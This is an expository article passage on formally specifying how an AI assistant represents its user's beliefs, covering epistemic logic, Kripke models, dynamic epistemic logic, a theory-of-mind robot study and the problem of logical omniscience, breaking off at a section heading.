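# Formal specifications for an AI system's representations of its users' beliefs

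## What does it mean to specify how an AI system represents its user's beliefs?

A formal specification of an AI system's representations of its user's beliefs is a condition on what the system may represent the user as believing, stated precisely enough that anyone can recognise a violation. Systems that help people need such representations. For example, a tutoring program has to judge which step of a proof the student has misunderstood, and a scheduling assistant has to judge whether its user already knows that a meeting has moved. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*, and computer scientists who try to build it call it machine theory of mind.

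Researchers have done much of that work without agreeing on what they are trying to build. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complained that they had picked a technique before defining the problem, and offered what the paper describes as the first rigorous definition. That complaint concerns theory of mind as a whole, including learning, prediction and explanation. Precise definitions of a single belief are decades older. They come from *epistemic logic*, the branch of logic that studies knowledge and belief, whose founding text is Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The next question is how far those definitions can serve as conditions on an AI system's representation of its user's beliefs.

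### Ana and her assistant

The same invented example appears throughout. Ana runs long computations on a shared machine. Some weeks ago a colleague told her that the results are in the scratch folder (q). This morning she read in a maintenance notice that if q, then tonight's restart will erase the results (r). Both statements are true, she accepted both, and she would agree to either if asked. But she has not put them together, so she has made no plan to move the results.

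Ana's assistant has both messages on record. It follows the rule "warn Ana about r unless you represent her as already believing r". The exception is sensible because people stop reading an assistant's messages when it keeps repeating what they know.

Ana is the assistant's *user*, the person whose beliefs it represents, and also its *principal*, because it acts on her behalf. A *representation* is whatever inside the system stands for a fact about her beliefs. It may be an entry that anyone can read. In *UserHarness* (2026), a method for improving language models' reasoning about other minds, the model fills in a ledger of what the user has observed, what she believes, what others have told her and what she wants. A change updates her beliefs only if she observes it, and a message affects only the people who hear it. A neural network without a ledger has only numerical activations, where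 a representation of Ana's beliefs is much harder to find.

Rules like the one Ana's assistant follows have a long history. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a non-profit body that set standards for communication between software agents, put a similar condition on its basic message for passing on a fact. In FIPA (2002), an agent can "inform" another of p only if it believes p itself and does not already believe that the receiver believes p, believes the opposite or is uncertain either way. Agents use separate messages, "confirm" and "disconfirm", for receivers who are in doubt or mistaken. The sender does not have to find out what the receiver believes, because the condition about the receiver applies only where the sender already has a view.

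Such a rule is incomplete until someone says what its test means. *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* describes programs that contain explicit tests for knowledge, intended as a high-level way of specifying what agents should do. Such a program is text, whereas a *protocol* is a function that assigns an action to each internal state of the agent. Translating the text into the function is easy when the test is "x = 0", provided that the state includes the value of x. But for Ana's assistant, someone first has to say what it would be for her to believe r, and then which of the assistant's internal states count as representing her as believing r.

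### When is "Ana believes r" true?

Suppose Ana accepts q and "if q then r" but has not inferred r. We could say that she believes r, because it follows from what she accepts, or that she doesn't, because learning it would surprise her. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, treats these two senses of belief separately. An *explicit belief* is a sentence the person holds true. An *implicit belief* is a sentence that follows from her explicit beliefs, whether or not she has inferred it. Ana believes q and "if q then r" explicitly, but r only implicitly.

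A *formal semantics* defines a distinction like this by stating the conditions under which each sentence of a chosen language is true. In the notation used here, B(Ana, p) means "Ana believes p" and K(Ana, p) means "Ana knows p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the usual truth condition for knowledge in the tradition that began with Hintikka. K(Ana, p) is true in a situation exactly when p is true in every situation compatible with the information Ana has there.

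*Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) starts from a *belief base*, the set of sentences that an agent explicitly believes. An agent, Ana, explicitly believes p exactly when p is in her belief base. She implicitly believes p exactly when p is true in every situation that fits both her belief base and the information everyone shares. If Ana's base contains q and "if q then r" but not r, she does not explicitly believe r. She does implicitly believe r, because r is true in every situation where q and "if q then r" are both true.

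Their motive was practical. They argue that with standard epistemic logic, a robot can represent only what a human could come to believe given enough time and computing power, not what she believes now. Ana gets a warning if the assistant's warning rule refers to explicit belief, but not if it refers to implicit belief.

Unlike a belief, knowledge must be true. Ana would believe q even if her colleague had been wrong about the folder, but she could not then know q. Philosophers call knowledge *factive* because K(Ana, p) implies p, while B(Ana, p) does not. They have long disputed whether knowledge requires more than true belief, but a designer can often leave that question alone, and Lorini and Romero treat knowledge as correct belief. FIPA's explanatory text, however, uses "knowledge" as shorthand for "believes or is uncertain of", so an agent can "know" something false. Here the word has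 its factive sense.

The assistant's own state is a belief about a belief, or *nested belief*: B(assistant, B(Ana, r)). Current tests for language models also include this nesting. In *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark built on short narratives, the model labels each belief it attributes to a character with its order, which is 1 for "A believes p" and 2 for "A believes that B believes p". It also labels the belief as true, false or of unknown truth, and as explicit or implicit.

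### Three senses of "may"

To specify the assistant's representations is to fix what it may represent, and "may" has three senses here that are easy to run together.

In the *coherence* sense, the assistant may represent anything that doesn't involve a contradiction. An entry that both includes r in Ana's belief base and excludes it fails this test. Nearly everything else passes, including the false entries "Ana explicitly believes r" and "Ana believes the results are on her colleague's laptop".

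*Accuracy* requires more than consistency. The accurate entry records that Ana explicitly believes q and "if q then r" but has not drawn r. Checking for consistency is not enough for the assistant to find this entry. *Using Autoepistemic Logics for Understandable and Flexible User-Models* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem in another kind of user model, held by an agent that supports a person in exercising more. The user has told the agent that she puts health above social life and social life above comfort. By default, the agent treats a statement as false if nothing supports it. Nothing yet links health to comfort directly, so the agent concludes that she does not put health above comfort. The resulting model is consistent and almost certainly wrong. Wolff and colleagues repaired it by assuming that a person's priorities are transitive (if A ranks above B and B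 above C, then A ranks above C), a substantive assumption about people that does not follow from consistency alone.

A logic of belief usually doesn't explain how a system gets its information. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how one agent works out what another believes, makes this point about *dynamic epistemic logic*, the branch that models how knowledge changes as agents receive new information. In those models, the agents' states of knowledge are part of the initial set-up. The logic determines what else holds if Ana believes q, but the assistant has to work out from her messages and conduct whether she does believe it.

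An accurate representation of a user's beliefs can also be incoherent under a given logic. In the standard possible-worlds account, a person who believes q and "if q then r" also believes r. Ana believes both premises but not r, so an accurate description of her is a contradiction under that account. An assistant that followed this logic would have to reject the description, so designers have reason to examine a logic closely before requiring representations to be coherent with it.

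*Permission* is a matter of norms. Suppose Ana's colleague mentioned the scratch folder in a private conversation that the assistant could read but that Ana had told it to leave alone. The entry "Ana believes q" would be coherent and accurate, but the assistant would not have permission to hold it. If Ana instead let the assistant keep notes on anything to do with this job, the false entry "Ana explicitly believes r" would breach no permission. Restricting messages is not enough to specify these permissions. FIPA provides for an agent to refuse a request when it is unwilling to let another agent know something, but a *permission to know* covers the facts that the assistant may come to hold about Ana by any route, including inference.

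### Content and behaviour

A designer could try to avoid all this by specifying only what the assistant does, for instance that a warning about r must reach Ana before the restart unless she is already moving the results. An assistant that warned every user about every restart would meet that condition without representing Ana at all. For a single hazard this might be the better design, because it takes little effort to build and test, and an unnecessary warning does little harm.

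The condition on behaviour is not enough when the assistant's rule refers to what Ana believes. Suppose the assistant has the entry "Ana believes r", so it stays silent and the restart erases her results. An auditor who compares its conduct with its rule finds no breach, because the rule requires silence given that entry. The fault is in the content of the representation, so only a specification of content can identify it. A simple one would require the assistant to represent Ana as believing r only if she explicitly believes r.

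An assistant can predict a user's behaviour correctly and still be wrong about her beliefs. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that AI systems with a theory of mind typically optimise for predicting what someone will do, such as whether an opponent will cooperate or escalate, rather than for representing the person's mental state accurately. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Ana will log off at six without touching the scratch folder. She might do that because she has not concluded r, or because she has and no longer needs the results. The prediction is the same in both cases, but a warning would save her work in the first and waste her time in the second. The paper proposes accuracy about beliefs as a training target in its own right, so that developers could improve the model of the person separately from the policy that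 acts on it.

An explicit account of content also gives the user something to correct. Wolff and colleagues' user model separates what the user has entered, which counts as the agent's knowledge, from what the agent has assumed, which counts as its beliefs and can be dropped when new information conflicts with it. The agent can therefore explain which information a suggestion is based on, and the user can change a wrong entry. Ana, for example, could open the record, find "believes r" marked as an assumption, and delete it. These benefits are inferred from the design, and Wolff and colleagues left for later work whether such a model makes an agent easier to understand or trust.

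To check a system against a specification of content, someone has to find that content in the system and compare it with the specified condition. FIPA encountered this problem early. It required agents that claimed to conform to its standard to behave in accordance with definitions written in terms of belief and intention, but it did not say how to build them. An agent's goal could be stored in an explicit data structure or be implicit in the running state of a simple program. FIPA also acknowledged that it had not solved the problem of showing that an implementation was correct with respect to its formal model. If no one can read the representation, a content specification still defines what would count as a mistake, but no one can use it to tell whether the system has made one.

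### Where idealised reasoning enters

Such a specification can idealise the user's beliefs. FIPA glosses its belief operator as "(implicitly) believes" and gives it a standard possible-worlds model, which assumes *logical omniscience*, that people believe every consequence of what they believe. If an assistant fits this definition and believes that Ana believes q and "if q then r", it also believes that she believes r, so the condition for informing her of r fails.

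It can also enter through the knowledge a designer attributes to the assistant. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, examined an external, information-based notion of machine knowledge, in which an observer ascribes knowledge to the machine according to what its state rules out, whether or not the machine could work out the answer. They showed that the properties of this notion depend subtly on assumptions about the system. Under the notion's usual form, an assistant with Ana's messages in its logs knows everything about her that follows from those logs, including conclusions it has never computed and might not be able to compute before the restart. A designer could therefore write a specification that allows Ana to miss r, yet unknowingly assume that the assistant knows everything that follows from its information about her.

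## How does possible-worlds semantics describe a user's beliefs?

The possible-worlds account describes Ana's beliefs by the possibilities she has not ruled out. A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, so it makes every sentence of the chosen language true or false. If the language has only two basic sentences, q (the results are in the scratch folder) and r (tonight's restart will erase the results), there are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values. Yesterday Ana's colleague had told her about the folder, but she had not seen the maintenance notice. She had ruled out the two worlds where q is false, so she believed q, which is true in both remaining worlds. She had no belief about whether r is true, because it is true in one of those worlds and false in the other.

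Hintikka was the first to spell out knowledge and belief in these terms. He worked with partial descriptions of worlds, whereas most logicians since the 1960s have used a structure that bears the name of the philosopher Saul Kripke. A *Kripke model* has three parts:

- a non-empty set of worlds
- for each agent, an *accessibility relation*, which links each world to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out there
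- a *valuation*, which lists the worlds where each basic sentence is true.

It helps to picture the accessibility relation as arrows between worlds. The truth clause for belief is then:

> B(i, p) is true at world w exactly when p is true at every world that agent i's arrows reach from w.

The clause does not require an arrow from w to itself, which allows a user's beliefs to be false. If Ana's colleague had been wrong, q would be false in the actual world. But Ana's arrows would still lead only to worlds where q is true, so B(Ana, q) would be true.

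The designer has to choose the basic sentences before building the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that standard epistemic logic assumes these sentences cover everything the agent could consider. A model built from q and r cannot show Ana learning that the machine has a second scratch folder.

### What each axiom assumes about Ana

So far the arrows can run in any pattern. Each restriction on the pattern guarantees a general principle about belief, which logicians call an axiom. The table lists the five axioms that matter most here, where B(p) means "Ana believes p".

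| Axiom | Principle | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | If B(if p then s) and B(p), then B(s) | None |
| D | Ana never believes a contradiction | *Serial*: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| T | If B(p), then p is true | *Reflexive*: every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | If B(p), then B(B(p)) | *Transitive*: if arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one runs from w to u |
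| 5 | If not B(p), then B(not B(p)) | *Euclidean*: if arrows run from w to v and from w to u, one runs from v to u |

Axiom T shows why the two columns match. If every world has an arrow to itself, a sentence that is true at all the worlds Ana's arrows reach from w must also be true at w. If some world w lacks that arrow, let p be true everywhere except at w. Ana then believes p at w, where p is false. Axiom D fails at any world that no arrow leaves, because there are no reachable worlds where a sentence could be false, so by the clause she believes every sentence, including contradictions.

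Axiom K holds in every Kripke model, however the arrows connect the worlds, so a designer who uses these models has to accept it. This is why the model represents Ana as believing r. This morning's notice ruled out the world where q is true and r is false, and r is true in the only world still compatible with her beliefs.

The usual logic of belief is KD45, named for its axioms. For knowledge, T replaces D because nobody can know a falsehood, and the result is S5. Many works use this pair of logics, including the standard textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). In S5, the accessibility relation is reflexive and Euclidean, and therefore also symmetric and transitive, so it divides the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart.

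Philosophers have disputed both of the axioms about self-knowledge. Hintikka accepted 4 for knowledge and rejected 5. On his account, an arrow leads from one state of information to another in which the agent knows at least as much. An arrow can therefore run from Ana's state yesterday to a state in which she has read the notice, but not back. T and 5 together would require the return arrow. Timothy Williamson has argued against 4 for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. For a user model, 5 is the more demanding axiom. It implies that if Ana has never wondered whether the folder has a backup, she believes that she has no belief about it.

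A designer who wants to represent both what Ana knows and what she believes has to combine the two systems. The obvious way is to assume that knowledge satisfies 5, belief satisfies D, and Ana believes whatever she knows. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, it follows that nobody can believe they know something that is in fact false. Suppose Ana believes she knows q, but her colleague was wrong about the folder and q is false. Then she does not know q. By 5 she knows that she does not know it, so she believes that too. She now believes both that she knows q and that she does not, which D forbids. Yet an assistant often has to deal with people who believe they know something false. If the designer also assumes that people believe they know whatever they believe, knowledge and belief become the same thing. One solution is to apply "Ana believes whatever she knows" only to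 sentences that do not themselves mention knowledge or belief. Another is to give up 5 for knowledge, which seems better for a human user, since 5 was already doubtful.

### Where the arrows come from in a computer system

In the examples above, someone decided where the arrows go. For a computer system, a designer can derive them from how the system works, using the *interpreted systems* method that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi set out in their 1995 textbook. Each agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information it has access to. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* describes a *global state* as a list (s_e, s_1, ..., s_n) of the environment's state and the local state of each of the n agents. A *run* is one possible history of the whole system, and a *point* is a moment in a run. An agent knows p at a point exactly when p is true at every point, in any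 run, where the agent has the same local state.

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so knowledge defined this way always satisfies S5. *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* confirms that every such system yields an S5 model.

For example, suppose the assistant's local state is its log, which contains the entry "Ana opened the notice". If the mail program writes that entry only when someone scrolls to the end of a message, then Ana has scrolled to the end at every point where the log looks like this, so the assistant knows that she has. If the program also writes the entry when a message appears in the preview pane, then at some points with an identical log she never looked at the notice, so the assistant does not know whether she scrolled to the end. According to *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, an agent's local state alone does not determine what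 the agent knows, because that also depends on which other runs are possible.

This is again the external notion of machine knowledge, because the designer ascribes the knowledge whether or not the assistant computes it. The designer also decides what counts as the local state. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) gives the rule of thumb that it should contain the local information an agent may use when choosing what to do. If the assistant cannot consult archived messages while deciding whether to warn Ana, those messages do not belong in its local state, even if they are stored on the same disk.

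This method suits the assistant better than it suits Ana, because nobody has access to her local state. A designer could substitute a list of what she has observed. The definition also yields only knowledge, which is always true, so the designer still needs a separate set of arrows to represent her false beliefs, and the interpreted system does not supply them.

### Following the arrows to a belief about a belief

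Nested beliefs need no extra rule, because the truth clause for belief can be applied repeatedly. B(assistant, B(Ana, q)) is true at the actual world if q is true at every world that can be reached from there by following one of the assistant's arrows and then one of Ana's.

A model with three worlds shows how the assistant and Ana can both be right about the folder while the assistant is unsure whether Ana believes q. The proposition q is true at w1 and w2 and false at w3, and w1 is the actual world. Both agents have an arrow from every world to itself. The assistant also has arrows in both directions between w1 and w2, and Ana has arrows in both directions between w2 and w3. At w1, Ana's only arrow leads back to w1, so she believes q. The assistant's arrows lead to w1 and w2, so it also believes q. But at w2 Ana does not believe q, because one of her arrows leads to w3, where q is false.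 Since the assistant considers w2 possible, B(assistant, B(Ana, q)) is false at w1, and an assistant that follows the FIPA condition may tell her about the folder.

The folder is in the same place in w1 and w2, which differ only in what Ana believes. A model of several agents often needs such duplicates. No fixed, finite number of worlds is enough to represent every possible pattern of beliefs about beliefs, but any particular sentence has an exact truth condition, however deeply the beliefs in it are nested.

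### Sally, Anne and the unseen move

A Kripke model represents one moment, but an assistant's user keeps learning things. Halpern and Moses (2000) observe in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that communication in a distributed system can be seen as transforming the system's state of knowledge. Dynamic epistemic logic gives exact rules for such transformations. It represents what happens with a second structure, the *event model*. As Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) define it in *DEL-ToM*, an event model contains a set of possible events and, for each agent, arrows from each event to the events the agent considers possible when it takes place. Each event also has a *precondition*, which must be true for it to happen, and a *postcondition*, which states what it changes.

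*Product update* combines the two structures into a new Kripke model:

1. The new worlds are all the pairs (w, e) in which world w satisfies the precondition of event e.
2. An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when that agent has an arrow from w to v in the old model and from e to f in the event model.
3. A basic sentence keeps its old truth value in the new world unless the event's postcondition changes it.

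The standard test case adapts a false-belief test for young children that psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally believes the marble is.

One world, w, is enough to model the situation after Sally has left and before Anne acts. The marble is in the basket at w, and both girls have an arrow from w to itself. The event model for Anne's action has two events, *move* and *nothing*. *Move* has the precondition that the marble is in the basket and the postcondition that it is in the box and no longer in the basket. *Nothing* has no precondition and changes no facts. *Move* is the event that actually takes place. Anne can see what she is doing, so each of her arrows leads from an event to itself. Sally neither sees nor suspects the move,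 so both of her arrows lead to *nothing*.

World w satisfies both preconditions, so the update produces two worlds, (w, move) and (w, nothing). The postcondition puts the marble in the box at (w, move), and it stays in the basket at (w, nothing). Sally had an arrow from w to w and has one from *move* to *nothing*, so by the second rule she now has an arrow from (w, move) to (w, nothing). The same rule gives her an arrow from (w, nothing) to itself, and gives Anne an arrow from each world to itself. An asterisk marks the actual world:

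```
BEFORE THE MOVE

  [ w* ]
  marble in basket
  Sally: arrow to itself
  Anne:  arrow to itself

AFTER THE MOVE

  [ (w, move)* ]  ------ Sally ----->  [ (w, nothing) ]
  marble in box                        marble in basket
  Anne: arrow to itself                Sally: arrow to itself

Anne:  arrow to itself
```

In the diagram, the marble is really in the box. Sally's only arrow from the actual world leads to (w, nothing), so she believes that the marble is in the basket. Anne believes that it is in the box and that Sally believes it is in the basket. Sally wrongly believes that Anne believes it is in the basket, because Anne's arrow from (w, nothing) leads back to (w, nothing). Axiom T fails for Sally, as it should for someone with a false belief, because she has no arrow from the actual world to itself. Axioms D, 4 and 5 hold.

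### Checking a condition by machine

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander describe a variant in which Sally secretly watches through a window. This requires three events: *watched move*, *unwatched move* and *nothing*. The event that takes place is *watched move*. Sally's arrow from *watched move* leads back to *watched move*, and her other arrows lead to *nothing* as before. Anne does not know about the window, so her arrow from *watched move* leads to *unwatched move*. Her arrows from *unwatched move* and *nothing* each lead back to the event they start from.

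Suppose a specification requires Anne's representation of Sally to be accurate, meaning that if Anne believes that Sally believes p, then Sally believes p. A program can check this for "the marble is in the basket" by working outwards from the smallest part of the sentence. After the update, the marble is in the basket only at (w, nothing). Sally's arrows lead there from (w, unwatched move) and from (w, nothing), so "Sally believes it is in the basket" is true at those two worlds and false at the actual one, (w, watched move). Anne's arrow from the actual world leads to (w, unwatched move), so she believes that Sally believes it. Her representation therefore violates the specification, and the program can report the sentence and the world where it fails.

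Computer scientists call this procedure *model checking*. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the sentence. It also requires no interpretation, which is a strength in a specification language because two auditors who accept the same model cannot reach different verdicts on whether a condition holds in it.

The basic form of the logic, however, handles corrections badly. If Sally comes back in the original story and looks in the box while Anne watches, the event *look* has the precondition that the marble is in the box, and both girls see it happen. The update keeps (w, move), which satisfies the precondition, and removes (w, nothing), which does not. Sally's arrows led only to (w, nothing), so she now has none and believes every sentence, including every contradiction, although she has only found the marble. The model needs a record of which worlds she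 would fall back on. *Plausibility models* provide one by ranking the worlds an agent considers, so that others remain when the highest-ranked worlds are removed. An assistant that corrects its user would need this extension or something like it, because a correction is an event that contradicts what the user believed.

### A robot that tracks who saw what

Dissing and Bolander published their paper in 2020 to show that the logic could run on a physical robot. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot, and two depth cameras on tripods. Two participants stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes, and could move the cubes or leave the room. Neural networks detected people and faces, and printed markers identified the cubes and boxes. When a cube in someone's hand disappeared into a box, the program recorded an action and updated its Kripke model.

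The robot used a simplified product update. For each action, the program made two copies of the existing worlds, one where the action had happened and one where nothing had changed. Anyone who saw the action kept their arrows within the changed copy. Everyone else's arrows led from the changed copy to the unchanged one, as Sally's did. Copying doubles the number of worlds, so ten actions could turn one world into 1,024. However, worlds that can't be reached from the actual world by following arrows make no difference and can be dropped. In the scenarios the paper describes, the program updated its worlds and answered questions in real time.

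Dissing and Bolander tested the robot on 50 people who were unfamiliar with it, in 25 trials. It identified the participants' false beliefs correctly in all 25. In most trials, though, it missed at least one action, usually because someone moved a cube too fast for the cameras, and the participant had to repeat the action. The result therefore shows that the robot reasoned correctly once it had detected the events correctly, but an assistant that follows a user through a working day cannot ask her to repeat the actions it misses.

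Dissing and Bolander also designed a harder task on paper and acted it out in front of the robot without reprogramming it. A leaves the room. B moves the cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot correctly answered where the cube was and where A believed B thought it was. As far as they knew, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

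The robot could also decide when to speak, using a rule close to the one Ana's assistant follows. When a person said they had come for a particular cube, the robot checked whether the cube was in a box and the person did not believe it was there. If so, the robot told them where it was. Otherwise it stayed silent. Dissing and Bolander describe this as a check for false beliefs, but the condition also covers a person who has no idea where the cube is. A helpful robot should probably tell that person too. Dissing and Bolander assumed that the robot was never wrong about the cubes, and noted that standard models cannot represent people recovering from false beliefs. They suggested plausibility models to address both limitations.

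### Using the logic to mark a language model's reasoning

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu and colleagues used the same logic to mark the steps in a language model's ordinary-text reasoning about a story. They generated 20,000 examples with a script from Hi-ToM, a benchmark of questions such as "Where does Owen think Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is?" A simulator based on dynamic epistemic logic calculated the correct belief after every sentence of each story. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote step-by-step answers to the same questions, and the researchers used the simulator's results to mark each step right or wrong. They then trained a *verifier*, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, to predict whether a step was correct.

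At test time, a smaller model wrote up to 1,024 separate answers to a question, each with its chain of beliefs. The verifier scored the steps. The program then added the scores of all the chains that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The table compares the percentage of correct answers, averaged over question types, for this method and for a single attempt by the same model.

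| Model | Hi-ToM, one attempt | Hi-ToM, with verifier | Human-written stories, one attempt | Human-written stories, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 21.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 89.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 36.1 | 60.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | not reported | not reported |

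The gains on Hi-ToM are large, but the test stories came from the same generator as the training data. Wu and colleagues also chose the best of four ways of combining the step scores, which may inflate the results. The human-written stories are a fairer test of whether the verifier generalizes, and there the stronger model gained only 5 points. When the program simply took the most common answer, accuracy did not improve with more attempts, so the verifier contributed to the gains.

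The method raised average scores, which supports Wu and colleagues' claim that it improves performance consistently, but some individual results fell. In a variant where the verifier guided the reasoning step by step, Qwen3-8B rose from 60.4 to 87.0 per cent overall but fell from 96.5 to 80.0 on questions about where the object really was. On the human-written false-belief stories, the smallest model fell from 14.5 to 12.5 per cent. These results concern written chains of reasoning and don't show what the models represent internally.

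The simulator could mark every step because the stories follow fixed conventions. For example, the model's instructions include the rule that a listener believes a speaker's claim about the object if the listener left the room before the speaker did. This rule determines what each character believes after hearing the claim, so the marks are exact for characters in these stories. Real listeners also consider whether the speaker tends to be reliable, and may have reasons to doubt a claim that the rule would have them accept. To mark reasoning about Ana, a developer would need a rule for how she responds to what people tell her.

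### Who supplies the model?

The main objection to using possible-worlds semantics for user models is that a designer has to supply the person's epistemic state. *The Theory of Mind Utility* illustrates the difficulty with a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside, but a friend she trusts has told her that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. In dynamic epistemic logic, the friend's remark can be modeled as an event that removes every world where the bag contains chocolate. The model then correctly predicts that Sam believes the bag contains popcorn, but only because the designer had already decided that she would believe her friend. Standard announcements in this logic are truthful and public, and representing different degrees of trust requires an extension such as plausibility models.

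Gurney and Marsella propose starting from an ordered record of what Sam has encountered and how credible each source is. The observer generates candidate accounts of her beliefs, compares each with her behaviour, and accepts one that fits well enough. This addresses a question that dynamic epistemic logic leaves aside, but it still needs input. In their demonstration program, Gurney and Marsella set Sam's trust in her friend by hand, at 0.90. They also leave open how an observer should score the fit between a candidate and someone's behaviour.

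A defender of the possible-worlds account can reply that a specification language does not have to explain how a system finds the right answer. This is partly fair, since the truth clause still defines what it would be for the assistant to be wrong about Ana. But the assistant has to choose a model before it can check anything. Its log entry "Ana opened the notice" fits a model in which she has read the whole notice and B(Ana, r) is true. It also fits one in which the notice only appeared in her preview pane and B(Ana, r) is false. If the assistant picks the first model and Ana never looked at the notice, model checking will return the correct answer for that model, and the assistant will not warn her.

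## Where does logical omniscience misdescribe a user?

The truth clause for belief cannot represent a user who has missed a consequence of her beliefs. Suppose Ana believes certain sentences, and s follows logically from them. Her arrows lead only to worlds where all those sentences are true. Since s follows from them, s is true at those worlds too, so by the clause she believes s. This holds however many sentences there are and however long a proof of s would be.

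Logical omniscience combines several *closure properties*, rules that generate further beliefs from the ones a person has. A designer may find some more acceptable than others.

| Closure property | What it requires of Ana |
|---|---|
| Logical truths | She believes every sentence that is true in all possible worlds |
| Implication | If she believes p and "if p then s", she believes s |
| Equivalence | If p and s are true in exactly the same worlds, she believes both or neither |
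| Conjunction | If she believes p and believes s, she believes "p and s" |

Closure under implication is axiom K, which holds in every Kripke model. A designer who rejects it therefore needs a different kind of model, and the choice of model determines which other properties still hold.

One option is to keep the remaining rules of proof. Besides K, the minimal logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out has a rule of *generalisation*, which says that if the logic proves a sentence, it also proves that Ana believes it. Without K, this rule still gives her every logical truth, but none of the other three properties. She could believe only q, "if q then r" and the logical truths. She would then not believe r, the conjunction of her two premises, or even "q and q", which is equivalent to q.

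Another option is to keep identifying what Ana believes with a set of worlds. Equivalence then still holds, because equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, and this makes K hard to avoid. If conjunction also holds, Ana believes "q and (if q then r)". That sentence is true in the same worlds as "q and r", so she believes "q and r" too. To deny that she believes r, the designer would have to claim that she believes "q and r" but not its second half.

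### How the assistant comes to stay silent

The assistant has both of Ana's messages on record and correctly believes that she believes q and "if q then r". In a possible-worlds model, the rest follows:

1. "Ana believes q" and "Ana believes that if q then r" are true at every world v that the assistant's arrows reach.
2. So q and "if q then r" are true at every world u that Ana's arrows reach from v.
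3. No possible world makes both of those true and r false, so r is true at u.
4. This holds for every such u, so Ana believes r at v. It also holds for every such v, so the assistant believes that Ana believes r.

The assistant therefore follows its warning rule by staying silent, and the restart erases her results. The messages on record were accurate and the program had no bug.

More data would not have helped. Each further message that Ana accepts can only rule out worlds, which can only add to the beliefs the model attributes to her about the folder and the restart. The assistant could not learn much from her reactions either. If she wrote this afternoon that she had no idea her results were at risk, the model could accommodate her remark only by giving up one of the premises, so the assistant would conclude that she had forgotten where the results were or had not read the notice. If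 it kept both premises and looked for another reason why she has not moved the results, it might conclude that she does not want them.

### Consequences that take too long to work out

Some consequences are beyond a user because finding them takes too much computation. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give an example from computer security, where an analyst may want to describe an eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number. A number has the same prime factors in every possible world, so an eavesdropper in a possible-worlds model knows the factors of any number she can identify, and a code that relies on the difficulty of factoring would not keep her out. A real eavesdropper could work out with a pencil that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but no published method would let her use an ordinary computer to factor the 600-digit numbers that some encryption systems use.

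Speed alone would not make a reasoner omniscient in practice, because the work of checking what follows grows too quickly. The obvious way to check whether a conclusion follows is to go through every combination of truth values for the basic sentences and look for one that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Ten basic sentences have 1,024 combinations, and each further sentence doubles the number. A reasoner who becomes a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more sentences in the same time.

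Cleverer methods often avoid most of this work, but no known method is fast in every case. Halpern and Pucella note that deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is valid is *co-NP-complete*. If a method could always do this in polynomial time, computers could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and many long arguments are easy to check. It also doesn't explain why Ana missed r, because her inference takes a single step.

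### Premises that a person has not put together

Ana's difficulty is that she learned her premises weeks apart and has never thought of them together. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes this kind of failure as a problem of access, not ignorance. In one of his examples, he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. A friend could explain the threat move by move, and no single step would be news to him, since he knew how every piece could move.

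His other example is explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a two-digit number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with the digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. He says she already knew everything he told her, and the explanation only made it explicit.

An assistant designed to delete every sentence its user explicitly believes could delete a useful warning. A warning to Ana might read, "Your results are in the scratch folder, and if they are there, tonight's restart will erase them." She already explicitly believes both halves, so the assistant would delete the whole message, even though reading the two halves together would help her.

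Beliefs that a person keeps apart can also conflict. Suppose Ana expects the results to survive the night, so she puts "copy results from scratch folder" in her calendar for tomorrow. She then believes q, "if q then r" and not-r, and no possible world makes all three true. A model that satisfies axiom D cannot represent her. A model without D can represent her only by giving her no arrows, and she then believes every sentence, as Sally did after she looked in the box. Neither model describes someone who has overlooked a conflict between a notice and a calendar entry.

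Some philosophers model such a person as having separate bodies of belief, or *fragments*, each consistent. Schwarz finds this more promising than adding impossible worlds, but too simple. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

### Equivalent descriptions

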